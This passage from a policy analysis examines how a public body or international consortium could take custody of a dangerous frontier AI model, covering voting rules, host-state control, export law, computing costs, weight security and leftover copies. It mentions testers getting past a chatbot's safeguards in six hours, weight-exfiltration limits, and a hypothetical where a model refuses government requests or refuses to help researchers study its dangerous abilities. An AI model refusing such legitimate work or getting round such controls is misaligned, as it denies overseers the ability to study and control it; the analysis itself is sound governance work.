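5. It shares some information with rivals such as China, to reassure them, but doesn't admit them.

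The fourth phase concerns the chips for future models. A company that joined would train its next model inside the partnership but, as far as the plan specifies, keep its previous one on its own servers.

In the second phase, the partnership could either run the model centrally and let members use it through an online interface, or send the weights to licensed organisations in each member country. Belfield compares the second option to an enrichment plant shipping fuel to power stations. Sending out the weights of a dangerous model would be a mistake, because each licensed organisation would be another place they could be stolen from.

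Belfield compares the allied project with private and national ones on seven criteria and ranks it best on five, including legitimacy and safety. It ranks second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, which he offers as a contribution to the debate. The low rank for feasibility seems right, because Washington would have to share something it could have alone.

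*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) leaves out both the United States and China. It addresses "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with good researchers and some computing power but too little to compete alone. By its figures for October 2025, the United States had computing power equal to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the rest of the G7 together had 79,000, about 7% as much. The bridge powers would try to narrow this gap by pooling resources, recruiting researchers who have moved abroad, and betting on new methods. The paper estimates that a leading computing centre would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028, several times CERN's annual budget of a little over a billion Swiss francs.

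The partnership would have a few core sites, and members could contribute money, machines, data or staff. Some licences would go to all members equally and others in proportion to what they contributed. Appointed managers would run the partnership under the members' oversight, which should avoid long searches for consensus, but the blueprint contains no voting rule. The founders would choose whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them.

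This partnership would be a poor custodian as designed, because a custodian's main job is to withhold a dangerous model and the partnership would tend towards sharing it. Abecassis and colleagues count it as an advantage that members with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold the technology. That is good for a country that fears dependence on American AI.

### Bostrom's alternative

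Bostrom would rather leave advanced AI with private companies. Under his Open Global Investment model, individuals, foreign governments and state funds around the world could buy shares in them, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Some shares could carry more votes than others. A company's host government would regulate it and could block an unsafe product or halt development, but would promise not to nationalise it. The existing industry already roughly fits this model.

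He argues against copying CERN or Intelsat mainly because of the time it would take. Governments would have to negotiate a treaty, find enormous sums and build an untested organisation, whereas companies, shares and property law already exist. If advanced AI is only a few years away, the treaty might come too late. He thinks an Intelsat for AI would be closer to his model than a CERN would, because Intelsat's members invested for a return, although private investors couldn't take part directly. He claims only that his model looks more practical on short timelines, and says he holds this view without great conviction.

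He also argues that it is fairer than an American takeover. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so a national project would exclude the other 95.8% from ownership and control. He roughly estimates that ownership of such a project would be more unequal than global share ownership. This argument against nationalisation by one country is much weaker against a consortium of many. One LessWrong reader, who had turned down a chance to invest early in Anthropic, objected that the model would vastly reward founders and investors whose work had made the world more dangerous.

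Open Global Investment isn't a design for public custody, and in some ways it would prevent it. Bostrom suggests that companies could move weights and data centres abroad so that their home government couldn't seize everything. This would protect a company just as well from a government with good evidence that the company's model was dangerous as from a greedy one. To deal with a dangerous model, his proposal relies on regulation, which leaves the weights with the developer.

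### Receiving a model that already exists

None of these designs sets out how a consortium would take over an existing model. The main difficulty is that only a government, not a consortium, has the power to take property from an American company. If a developer were unwilling to give up its model, the United States would have to take it and then transfer it to the consortium.

Each handover of the weights could leave a copy behind. The other members would want proof that the developer and the US government had both deleted any copies, but the US government would have little reason to let Japanese or French inspectors search its classified networks. A treaty could reduce this problem by having the developer deliver the weights directly to the consortium under a US legal order. American officials would still have had time to make a copy, though, and the other members might never be sure that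 they hadn't.

The members would also need to agree on payment. If they valued the model at $6.1 billion, its market price in the earlier example ignoring the ban, a member with a 20% share would owe $1.22 billion. It might reasonably refuse to pay that much for a model it hoped never to use. And the consortium should have the right to turn down a model its site wasn't built to hold.

### Who could order a release

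Suppose the members of a consortium vote on whether to release a model to outside users. In this invented example, the United States holds 50% of the votes, Japan 20%, and Britain and Canada 15% each. A simple majority means more than half of the votes.

| Votes in favour | Total | Simple majority | Two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 50% | Fails | Fails |
| United States and Britain, or United States and Canada | 65% | Passes | Fails |
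| United States and Japan | 70% | Passes | Passes |
| United States, Britain and Canada | 80% | Passes | Passes |
| Japan, Britain and Canada | 50% | Fails | Fails |

Under a simple majority, the United States can veto a release but needs an ally to order one. Any other member's votes are enough, so Japan's extra 5 points give it no more power than Britain or Canada. Of the seven combinations of members that can pass a release, all depend on the United States' votes, while each other member's votes are essential in only one.

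The two-thirds rule gives Japan more power. The United States needs the support of either Japan or both Britain and Canada, so Japan can block a release if one of the two smaller members joins it. Five combinations of members can now pass a release. The United States is indispensable to all five, so it keeps its veto. Japan is indispensable to three, and Britain and Canada to one each.

Small changes in the voting rules would change who could release the model. If a release required half the votes instead of more than half, the United States could order one by itself, and so could the other three members together. If each member's votes were capped at 40%, as at Intelsat, and the excess divided equally among the other members, the United States would need two allies under the two-thirds rule. If each member had one vote, as at CERN, the three allies could release the model over American objections.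 No American government is likely to hand over a model on those terms.

A veto on release also protects nobody once the model is in use. If stopping it took two-thirds of the votes, the United States could keep it running against everyone else's wishes. The consortium could instead require two-thirds to start using a model but let any members with more than a third of the votes, enough to block a release, stop it later. The drawback is that members in a dispute about something else might shut down a model that hospitals or cyber defenders relied on.

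Belfield doubts that the consortium would make decisions by formal vote, which he thinks would risk deadlock or an American defeat. The United States would probably decide and consult its allies. They could complain, or leave and take their money, and some have resources that the United States needs, such as the chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML. This leverage is stronger while the consortium is still building. Once it has the model's weights, an ally that leaves gives up its influence and the model stays where it is.

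### The host state's control

The votes matter only if the host state respects them. Under Belfield's plan, the computing centres would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. That is probably the most secure arrangement available, but it would also give the largest member physical control of the centres. If the United States lost a vote, it could copy the model and use it anyway.

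The International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 shields the property of international organisations that the US president designates from search and confiscation, but the president can also withdraw these immunities by executive order. A treaty would offer stronger protection, though Congress can override it with a later statute. Bostrom points out that the other countries would then have no remedy in American courts. He gives the example of Roosevelt's wartime promise to Churchill of full cooperation on atomic energy after the war, which Congress overrode with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

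Bostrom thinks American property rights are more reliable than American treaties, because the Constitution protects foreign shareholders as well as Americans. He is probably right about money. But the Takings Clause requires the government to pay for property it takes and does not require it to return the property. Compensation would do little for a consortium formed to keep any single state from controlling a dangerous model.

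He also suggests a technical safeguard. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would work only while enough messages arrived. If six countries held keys and the machines needed three messages, any four could stop them by staying silent, but no single country could. This would give allies a real veto over the consortium's own machines, but it wouldn't stop the host from copying the weights to machines that didn't check for messages.

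A neutral host such as Singapore would have less use for a secret copy of the model and less computing power to run one, which is a good argument for putting the model there. But a great power could pressure such a host more easily. Every member with staff on the site would also have some chance to copy the file, wherever the site was, so moving the model out of the United States would change who could most easily cheat, but members would still be tempted to do so.

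### American export law

Moving an American model to Singapore would be an export, and the US government could forbid it. Even if the model stayed in the United States, an order like the one against Anthropic's models in June 2026 could bar a consortium's Japanese and British engineers from their own laboratory.

A consortium would therefore need a standing exemption from American export rules, one that the next administration couldn't cancel overnight. AUKUS, the defence pact that the United States, Britain and Australia announced in 2021, offers a partial precedent. Congress later authorised an exemption from many American arms export rules for Britain and Australia. It took effect in September 2024 and still excludes some of the most sensitive technologies. If two of America's closest allies waited three years for partial access to arms technology, a wider group would probably wait longer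 for the weights of a model that auditors had judged too dangerous for a company to hold.

A consortium without the United States would still be subject to export law. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that bridge powers would depend on American chips, at least until they could make their own. Running one finished model takes far fewer chips than training a series of new ones, so existing stocks might be enough for custody. But the most dangerous model would probably be American, and this consortium would have no way to get it.

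### China as a member, a rival or neither

Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, because the risk of espionage would be too high. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the United States and China leading MAGIC together. That makes sense if the aim is a worldwide ban, which would fail if China kept training models. Custody of a single model doesn't require Chinese membership in the same way, because a group of allies could lock up an American model whatever China did with its own.

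If China is excluded, it could see an allied consortium under American guard as an arms programme, just as it could a national custodian. Belfield hopes that sharing risk assessments and notice of training runs would calm such fears, and that the allies' involvement would make a secret surprise attack harder to organise. These measures suit training better than custody, because China could learn that no new model was in training and still not know what the consortium was doing with its existing one.

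Full membership would give Chinese staff a chance to copy the weights, so a limited role seems more realistic. China might hold one of the keys that keep the machines running, or send observers to check that the model serves only approved users. Even this would require far more trust than the two governments have shown.

In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue and the channel. It said only that it respected the American wording of the name, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

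The agreement left out most details. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the channel had no starting date and the two sides hadn't specified which incidents would justify using it or what they would tell each other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold. The experts in that article expected incident reports rather than joint governance. One of them, the former White House official Chris McGuire, has said that the summit's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

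On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi would take the dialogue further when they met in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of November 18–19. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in December.

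The exchange of testing methods is the item on that agenda most relevant to custody. A consortium that included China would need both governments to accept the same evidence that a model was dangerous, and shared tests would make this easier. But two governments can agree on how to test a model and still disagree about who should have it afterwards. Bessent himself warned against illusions about the differences between the two governments, and Trump has said he doesn't want to share America's lead in AI with China.

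## What would a public body need to operate the model?

A few hundred AI chips would probably be enough for a public body to run a finished model for a few hundred vetted users, and several governments already have that many. Serving the public would take about fifty times as many chips. A national custodian or a consortium would also need software, safeguards and expertise that don't come with the model's weights.

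### What has to move besides the weights

Running a model requires serving software, which spreads the weights over many chips and shares the chips among users. A custodian could adapt a free serving program, but a poor adaptation would be slow and expensive to run. Many of the largest models use only a small part of their weights for each token (a fragment of text that the model reads or writes). LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) explains that this design wastes the chips' capacity unless the software combines many requests, and that it loads some parts of the model more heavily than others. Running Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, efficiently on 128 chips required rethinking the whole system. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that another open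 model's performance improved 100-fold in the 26 days after its release, presumably in large part because of better software. Engineers at many companies work on open models like these, but a secret model would get only the improvements its custodian's own staff made.

The type of chip also matters. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B300 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* reports that generating a million tokens with the same model costs $0.10 on Nvidia's B300 chips and $0.44 on its older H100s, at the same speed for each user. At a higher speed, the H100s cost seven times as much as the B300s. Using another maker's chips would be a bigger problem. Google runs its Gemini models on chips it designs itself, while El Capitan, the classified supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, uses AMD's. To move a model from one maker's chips to another's, engineers would have to rewrite the low-level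 code and then check that the model still behaved the same way, because small differences in arithmetic can change its answers. An audit of the model on the old chips might not fully apply to the new ones.

Safety classifiers are separate programs that screen requests and answers. If a transfer order covered only the main model, the developer could leave them out, and the custodian's system would be more dangerous than the developer's. Classifiers also need upkeep. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that testers at the UK's AI Security Institute got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The institute shares such results with companies, which try to fix the weaknesses. A custodian might never notice an attack like this without monitoring, and it would need people who understood the classifiers to repair them.

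Public bodies already have good evaluation tools. The institute publishes its own, called Inspect. Livermore has helped build a testbed where energy companies and laboratories can attack AI models to measure their weaknesses, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. But the custodian would also need the developer's past test results to tell whether a strange answer was a new fault or something the model had done before.

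Training records describe the data, the model's known faults and the behaviour the developer trained into it. A custodian could manage without them for a while. According to The Star, the AI Security Institute's researchers find serious flaws without learning how companies train their top models. But the records make it much easier to explain a flaw, or to train it away without causing another. The records would need about as much protection as the weights, because they would help a thief build a similar model.

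### Staff who can leave

A public body would also need some of the people who know how these parts fit together, because documents can't replace all of them. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier lab, argues that the government can't control such a lab the way it once directed steel mills. Unlike a mill, which follows a known recipe, a lab keeps changing its methods, and its success depends on luck and the judgement of a few researchers. California's law on non-compete agreements lets these researchers move to a rival at will, and many are rich enough to turn down more money. Meta offered some researchers tens of millions of dollars and, according to jhallard, still hadn't caught up with the leading American labs.

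The essay describes a hypothetical case in which the government forces Anthropic to remove some of Claude's refusals. Three or four senior people leave within a month, investors lose confidence, and the government bails the company out in return for board seats. The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

This is a good argument against seizing a lab to stay ahead, but it is much weaker against taking a single finished model, because outsiders often run other people's models. *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer, shows how to run a Moonshot model on one machine with eight chips. But Moonshot published that model with instructions, and free software supports it. Nobody outside the developer would know a closed model so well, so the custodian would probably need some of the developer's engineers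 for several months. It could pay them well for that time without having to employ them permanently.

The argument still matters for any use that requires more training. In jhallard's scenario, Claude's refusals of some government requests come from its weights, so removing a classifier would not stop them. A public laboratory could face the same problem if the model refused to help researchers study its own dangerous abilities. jhallard also concedes that staff may lose their leverage as labs automate their research. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers stops functioning under pressure, but one run by 15 executives with automated research would be more like a defence contractor, which governments know how to manage.

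### How many chips each use needs

The number of chips needed to run one copy depends on the model and how far the custodian compresses it. Discoverer's eight chips run a version of Kimi K2.6 that stores most parameters in half a byte each. vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K2 Usage Guide* gives 16 chips as the minimum for Kimi K2 at one byte per parameter. For the newer Kimi K3, NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* lists a setup with 32 H200 chips, which is a reasonable guess for what a closed frontier model would need.

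A custodian that keeps the model in sealed storage needs no AI chips until someone wants to test it. It then needs 32 chips to run one copy.

The number for regular use depends on how much each chip can write. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces figures that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published for one day in February 2025. DeepSeek's service used 1,814 chips on average and wrote 168 billion tokens, so each chip wrote

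168 billion / 1,814 = 93 million tokens a day.

A closed frontier model may be bigger than DeepSeek's, and a custodian with few users can't combine their requests as efficiently. If each chip generated a tenth as many tokens as DeepSeek's chips do, it would produce 9.3 million a day.

A service at Argonne, a US national laboratory near Chicago, suggests how much researchers use. Tanikanti, Côté and colleagues (2025), in *FIRST*, report that it had 76 users and wrote over 10 billion tokens in ten months, or about 430,000 tokens per user per day. AI agents use many more tokens than a person asking questions, so suppose vetted researchers now need ten times as many. Then 300 of them need 1.3 billion tokens a day, which takes

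1.3 billion / 9.3 million = 140 chips.

If they all work during the same eight hours, they need three times as many, or 420. Rounded up to whole copies of 32 chips each, that makes 14 copies and 448 chips. (Tripling may be too cautious, because more than half of Argonne's requests came in large batches that could run overnight.)

A public body might keep a dangerous model available to the public because businesses could already depend on it when the government takes it. DeepSeek's service needed 2,224 chips at its peak, so a model that requires ten times as much computing power would need 22,240 to handle the same traffic. The costs below use DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour.

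| Use | Tokens written per day | Chips | Chip cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed storage, with four weeks of tests a year | None outside tests | 32 | $43,000 |
| Research by 300 vetted users | 1.3 billion | 448 | $7.8 million |
| Public service as busy as DeepSeek's | 168 billion | 22,240 | $390 million |

These figures exclude guards, buildings and staff. The research service would probably spend more on staff than on chips. The AI Security Institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 (about $195,000), so a hundred people on that salary would cost about $19.5 million a year. The assumptions about chips could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

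### What public bodies have in 2026

Several governments have enough chips for the research service. Venado, the supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory that runs OpenAI's o3, has 2,560 chips of roughly the same generation as DeepSeek's, so the 448 needed for the research service would be less than a fifth of them. Britain's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448. Germany's JUPITER, the largest machine in the EU's joint supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, has about 24,000, and a public service would use nearly all of them. If the research estimate were ten times too low, Venado and Isambard-AI wouldn't have enough spare chips either, since both are also used for other work.

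Supercomputers are also poorly suited to serving a model. They normally put each task in a queue, run it and free the chips for the next one, whereas a model service has to keep its weights loaded and answer within seconds. Argonne's service works around this by keeping a model loaded until nobody has used it for two hours. A harder problem appears at very large scale. *ExaServe* (2026) reports that in its tests, responses slowed drastically at every central gateway, even though the machines running the model kept up. A custodian couldn't simply remove the gateway, because it would need it to check users' identities and log their requests.

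Britain has the strongest public team. The AI Security Institute reports a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises it another £120 million over an unspecified period. The existing budget, about $88 million a year, could pay for the research service several times over but would cover less than a quarter of the cost of a public one. The institute's American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, enough to buy the research chips but to hire almost no one to run them. More British money goes to research than to operating models. UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, has £1.6 billion for AI from 2026 to 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*.

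The US national laboratories have more experience of running models. Jamison (2026) reports in *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community* that Argonne's service now has users at Los Alamos, Livermore and other laboratories. But the outside models it lists, from Google, Meta and OpenAI, are open-weight, so they don't need protection from theft. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which Keating describes as a $320 million effort to speed up science with AI, awarded another $159 million in October, Graham (2026) reports in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*. Bennet (2026) reports in *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* that the department also plans to build open-weight models of its own. Building them would be useful practice, though a custodian would also have to keep its models' weights secret.

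In January 2025, OpenAI and SoftBank announced plans for $500 billion of AI infrastructure, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. That is more than 5,000 times the AI Security Institute's annual budget. But AI companies use most of their computing power to train new models and serve very large numbers of users, and a custodian of one model for a few hundred people doesn't have to do either.

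### Who should run it

A civil-service agency would give ministers direct control and build up knowledge inside government. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau et al., 2023) argues that public bodies learn things by running AI that they can't learn by regulating it from a distance. Pay is the main weakness. Many of the AI Security Institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there, and some call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave. As staff left, an agency could lose much of its knowledge of the model in a couple of years, possibly to the developer it took the model from.

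The government could also own a laboratory and have a contractor run it. Los Alamos works this way, under Triad National Security. Its staff aren't civil servants, so it has more freedom to set pay, and it already has cleared scientists, classified networks and a supercomputer. The government can also replace the contractor without losing the laboratory. When Triad took over from another company in 2018, most of the employees stayed. This looks like the best arrangement available in the United States, although a contractor paid to run a model has some reason to exaggerate how useful the model is.

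Leaving the developer to run the model under public ownership would be the quickest solution, because the developer already has the software, chips and staff. It would also keep the model with a company the government had judged unfit to hold it. If the problem was weak security, the weights would stay behind the same security. If executives had ignored safety orders, those executives would still give the instructions, and the public owner would depend on them to learn what the model was doing. The developer would also be running the public model alongside its own competing products, and could use what it learned from one to benefit the other.

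The government could reduce this conflict by borrowing the developer's engineers instead of hiring the company. They would work in a public building, on public machines, under a public manager, and leave after a fixed handover period of perhaps six months. The developer would have no remote access. Leaving the company in charge for longer makes sense only if the transfer had nothing to do with its conduct, as in a bankruptcy.

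### Who would get access

The strongest candidates for access are people who could use the model to defend against the danger it poses, such as vaccine researchers, the staff who protect power grids and hospitals from hackers, and scientists studying why AI systems misbehave. Each would apply for a particular project with an end date. A panel separate from the operator should decide, much as a World Health Organization committee reviews experiments with smallpox. The panel would also need a faster procedure for emergencies. Rejected applicants should get reasons and a right of appeal, because otherwise officials could favour their friends.

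Much of the technology for enforcing such rules already exists. Argonne's gateway checks each user's identity, limits how many requests they can send, logs what they do, and can reserve particular models for particular groups. Users never connect directly to the machines that run the model. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) describes a similar service that keeps model files in a store only its administrators can open. Neither service was designed to protect a dangerous model, though. Argonne's passes requests through software on Amazon's cloud, which a custodian would have to replace with software on its own site.

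Limiting the number of users may be harder than vetting them. When OpenAI's model arrived at Los Alamos, demand was "immediately overwhelming", according to an official quoted in van der Weij's post. Engadget reports that OpenAI planned to give about 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories access to its models and have its own cleared researchers review selected uses. A custodian with a useful model would face similar pressure, and each new group would have a reasonable argument for access. It would help if the law capped the number of users and required the custodian to publish how many it had and what they used the model for.

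### How a fixed model ages

A model that nobody updates goes out of date, even though its weights don't wear out. It would lack information about new drugs, new laws or last month's software flaws unless users included it with their questions. Newer models would also overtake it, and in jhallard's scenario it may be worse within a year than what skilled hobbyists can run at home. That would be a serious loss for an army that wanted the best model available, but it is partly a relief for a custodian, because people who can get the same help elsewhere will stop applying to use the model, and the custodian can move it from a busy service into sealed storage.

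Safeguards become less effective over time because attackers keep finding new ways around them while the model stays the same. The custodian therefore has to update the classifiers for as long as anyone uses the model. It also has to keep old chips and software working, or move the model to new ones and test it again.

Retraining the model on recent information would make it more useful, but might also give it abilities that the original audit didn't cover, so the retrained model would need a new audit before anyone used it.

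## Could a public body stop the model from being stolen, copied or matched by rivals?

A public body's rules on who may use a model matter only while nobody else can run that model or an equally capable one. A well-run custodian could probably make theft much harder than most developers do today. It could do less about copies it doesn't know about, and custody alone wouldn't stop a rival from training an equally capable model.

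### How secure the weights would have to be

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research institute RAND (2024), lists 38 ways to steal a model. It also sets out the usual scale for protecting weights, which has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and limits on sharing accounts |
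| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, with checks on copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

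Each level includes everything below it. Even for SL5, RAND asks only for a plausible claim that the system would stop most of the worst attacks. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no defence could seriously hinder the best-resourced states.

Developers are well below SL5, the highest security level. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a leader of the non-profit SL5 Task Force estimated that most developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, puts them at about SL3, which isn't meant to stop a state. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, when an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day of the model's limited release. The group could use the model, which is less serious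 than losing the weights. Anthropic has adopted some measures close to SL4, such as allowing only approved programs to run.

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), SL5 has to withstand an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft standard puts the weights in sealed enclaves on a network with no outside connection. Only code that staff have tested and signed can run there, and nobody works alone near the machines. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

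A custodian might reach SL5 sooner because it has less to do. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 sites that only run finished models, and concludes that proven technology is enough to build them now. The sites would use data diodes, which let information through in only one direction, and would have few connections, fixed software and tight limits on who could enter. These restrictions would make most commercial services unworkable, but a public body serving a few hundred vetted researchers could accept most of them. Fixed software would be the hardest to accept, since the custodian has to keep updating its safety classifiers. RAND's next step is detailed design and prototypes, so its conclusion isn't yet based on a site that has survived a serious attack.

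Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from a think tank, points out that nobody can memorise a file of several terabytes or pass it on in conversation. A thief has to move a lot of data, so a limit on how fast data can leave helps a great deal, particularly when there are few users. The 300 researchers in the earlier example receive 1.3 billion tokens a day. At about 4 bytes of text per token, that is 5.2 gigabytes. If the hardware let out no more than this, a thief who used the whole allowance would need

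1,000 gigabytes / 5.2 gigabytes a day = 192 days

to extract a 1-terabyte model, and the researchers would get no answers in the meantime. A public service that wrote 168 billion tokens a day would have to let out 672 gigabytes, so a thief could take the whole model in a day and a half.

A patient thief could compress the file and then send it out using a small share of the network allowance each day. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits work at all and whether they harm legitimate users. Network limits also would not stop someone from walking out with the file on a hard drive.

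### Government advantages and government losses

A government can investigate its staff much more thoroughly than a company can, and its national laboratories already have cleared staff. Thiergart and colleagues call their five-tier vetting system the closest a private firm could come to government clearances, and they leave open whether it is good enough. A government's intelligence agencies may also learn of a planned theft by watching the thieves.

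A government can also threaten to retaliate. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere, who rated a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as the most important priority. Some of the authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security, but those companies don't sell deterrence. Much of the help a government can offer doesn't require a transfer, though. For example, Gekker and colleagues want it to share classified warnings with private developers.

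American agencies have failed to protect some of their own secrets. In March 2017, WikiLeaks began to publish material about the CIA's hacking tools. That October, a CIA task force concluded that an employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in the spring of 2016. The upper figure is equivalent to 34 copies of a 1-terabyte model. The task force found that staff shared administrator passwords, that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives, and that old data stayed available to users indefinitely. The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it, about a year later. The task force wrote that the agency might still not have known if the thief had quietly given the data to a hostile state. A court later sentenced Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, to 40 years in prison for the leak and other crimes.

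Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), copied a very large number of classified documents before he left for Hong Kong in May 2013. The NSA then began a programme to secure its networks. When the Defense Department's inspector general examined the programme in 2016, the agency still wasn't consistently locking its server racks. It hadn't meaningfully reduced the number of people who could transfer top-secret data, and it hadn't fully installed the software to monitor the users with the most access.

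Both men had security clearances, so vetting didn't prevent either loss. The missing controls were also fairly basic. RAND lists limits on shared accounts at SL1, and data centres that are always guarded or locked at SL3. A public body could build an SL5 facility where staff still work to SL1 standards. A custody law should therefore fund regular outside inspections as well as the building.

Letting very few people access the weights would help most. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance (an invented figure) of stealing them in a given year. The chance of a theft that year is then about 2% with 20 people (1 − 0.999²⁰) and 39% with 500. RAND's experts disagreed about whether a developer could reduce access to a few dozen people or fewer, because so much of its research involves the weights. A custodian that trains nothing could limit access more easily, since its outside researchers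 need only the model's answers.

Inspectors have no settled official standard to apply. IAPS found no security standard written specifically for AI data centres. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) began to fill this gap in July. It is a first draft for NIST, the US standards agency, and offers analysis and recommendations, but a custody law would need binding rules.

### Copies left behind

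A guarded building protects only the copies of a model inside it. RAND's list of ways to steal a model includes taking an extra, less secure copy, and a developer that has trained and sold a model for a year will have made many of these.

Besides backups and the copies at cloud companies, there are checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. A late checkpoint may be almost as capable as the finished model. Customers with their own installations, such as Los Alamos, also have copies. Some copies may be abroad, where an order to delete them may have no force. According to the May 2025 talk, researchers at some developers still kept weights on their own machines, including laptops.

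Fine-tuned versions of a model could be more dangerous than the original. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several kinds that developers keep for internal use, including models without safeguards and models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. Some may never go through a full evaluation. According to the essay, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report seems to group such versions under the parent model's name rather than list each one. A transfer order that identified models this way could miss the company's most dangerous one.

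A model file's cryptographic fingerprint changes completely if a single parameter changes, so inspectors can't use it to recognise altered versions. They could instead compare the parameters directly, because a fine-tuned model's parameters usually stay close to its parent's, while a separately trained model's don't. But inspectors can only make this comparison after someone has found a suspicious file.

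A court can order deletion, and auditors can check a good deal of the work. They can go through storage inventories and network logs, interview engineers, and watch staff wipe or shred the drives. Suppose there are 200 copies and the auditors have a 99% chance of finding each one. The chance that they find them all is

0.99²⁰⁰ = 13%.

These numbers are also invented, and the misses might not be independent. An audit that good would still miss at least one copy in most cases, like the smallpox vials that lay in a cold room for decades.

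Even if the auditors found every copy, they couldn't prove they had, because a developer that kept a spare drive in a safe could show them the same empty servers and logs as one that had deleted everything.

In 2010, Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a way to prove that a device has erased its memory. An inspector sends the device enough random data to fill all its storage, then asks for a calculation that the device can do only if it still holds all of that data. If the answer is right, the device has no room for its old contents. This could work for a known list of drives, but the developer could have already copied the weights to an unlisted drive.

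Encryption could do more if the developer used it from the start. If every stored copy of a model is encrypted and the only key sits in tamper-resistant hardware, destroying the key makes all the copies useless at once, including forgotten backups. RAND's SL5 already requires that nobody can recover a lost key. But chips have to decrypt the weights to run them, so the scheme depends on confidential computing, in which the chip keeps the readable weights out of reach of the rest of the machine. Thiergart and colleagues find that current chips fall short of what SL5 needs. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the main processor for some of their protection, and commercial designs don't account for physical attacks.

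A government that wants to prove deletion, or come close, would therefore have to impose these requirements before training begins. Avin's licence for training a high-risk model would be a natural place to include them. A custodian of an existing model has to assume that a copy might exist, and keep looking for one.

### Distillation and answers already given

A developer that has deleted a model's weights may still have millions of the model's answers, and so may its customers. Distillation, which trains a new model on such answers, does not require the weights.

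Copying a model by training another on its outputs can be cheap. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford paid less than $500 for 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model to teach a small Meta model to follow instructions. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them from its reasoning model R1, to improve several smaller models. If each example had 5,000 tokens, the total would be 4 billion tokens, which a service as busy as DeepSeek's generates in 34 minutes. At $10 per million tokens, they would cost $40,000.

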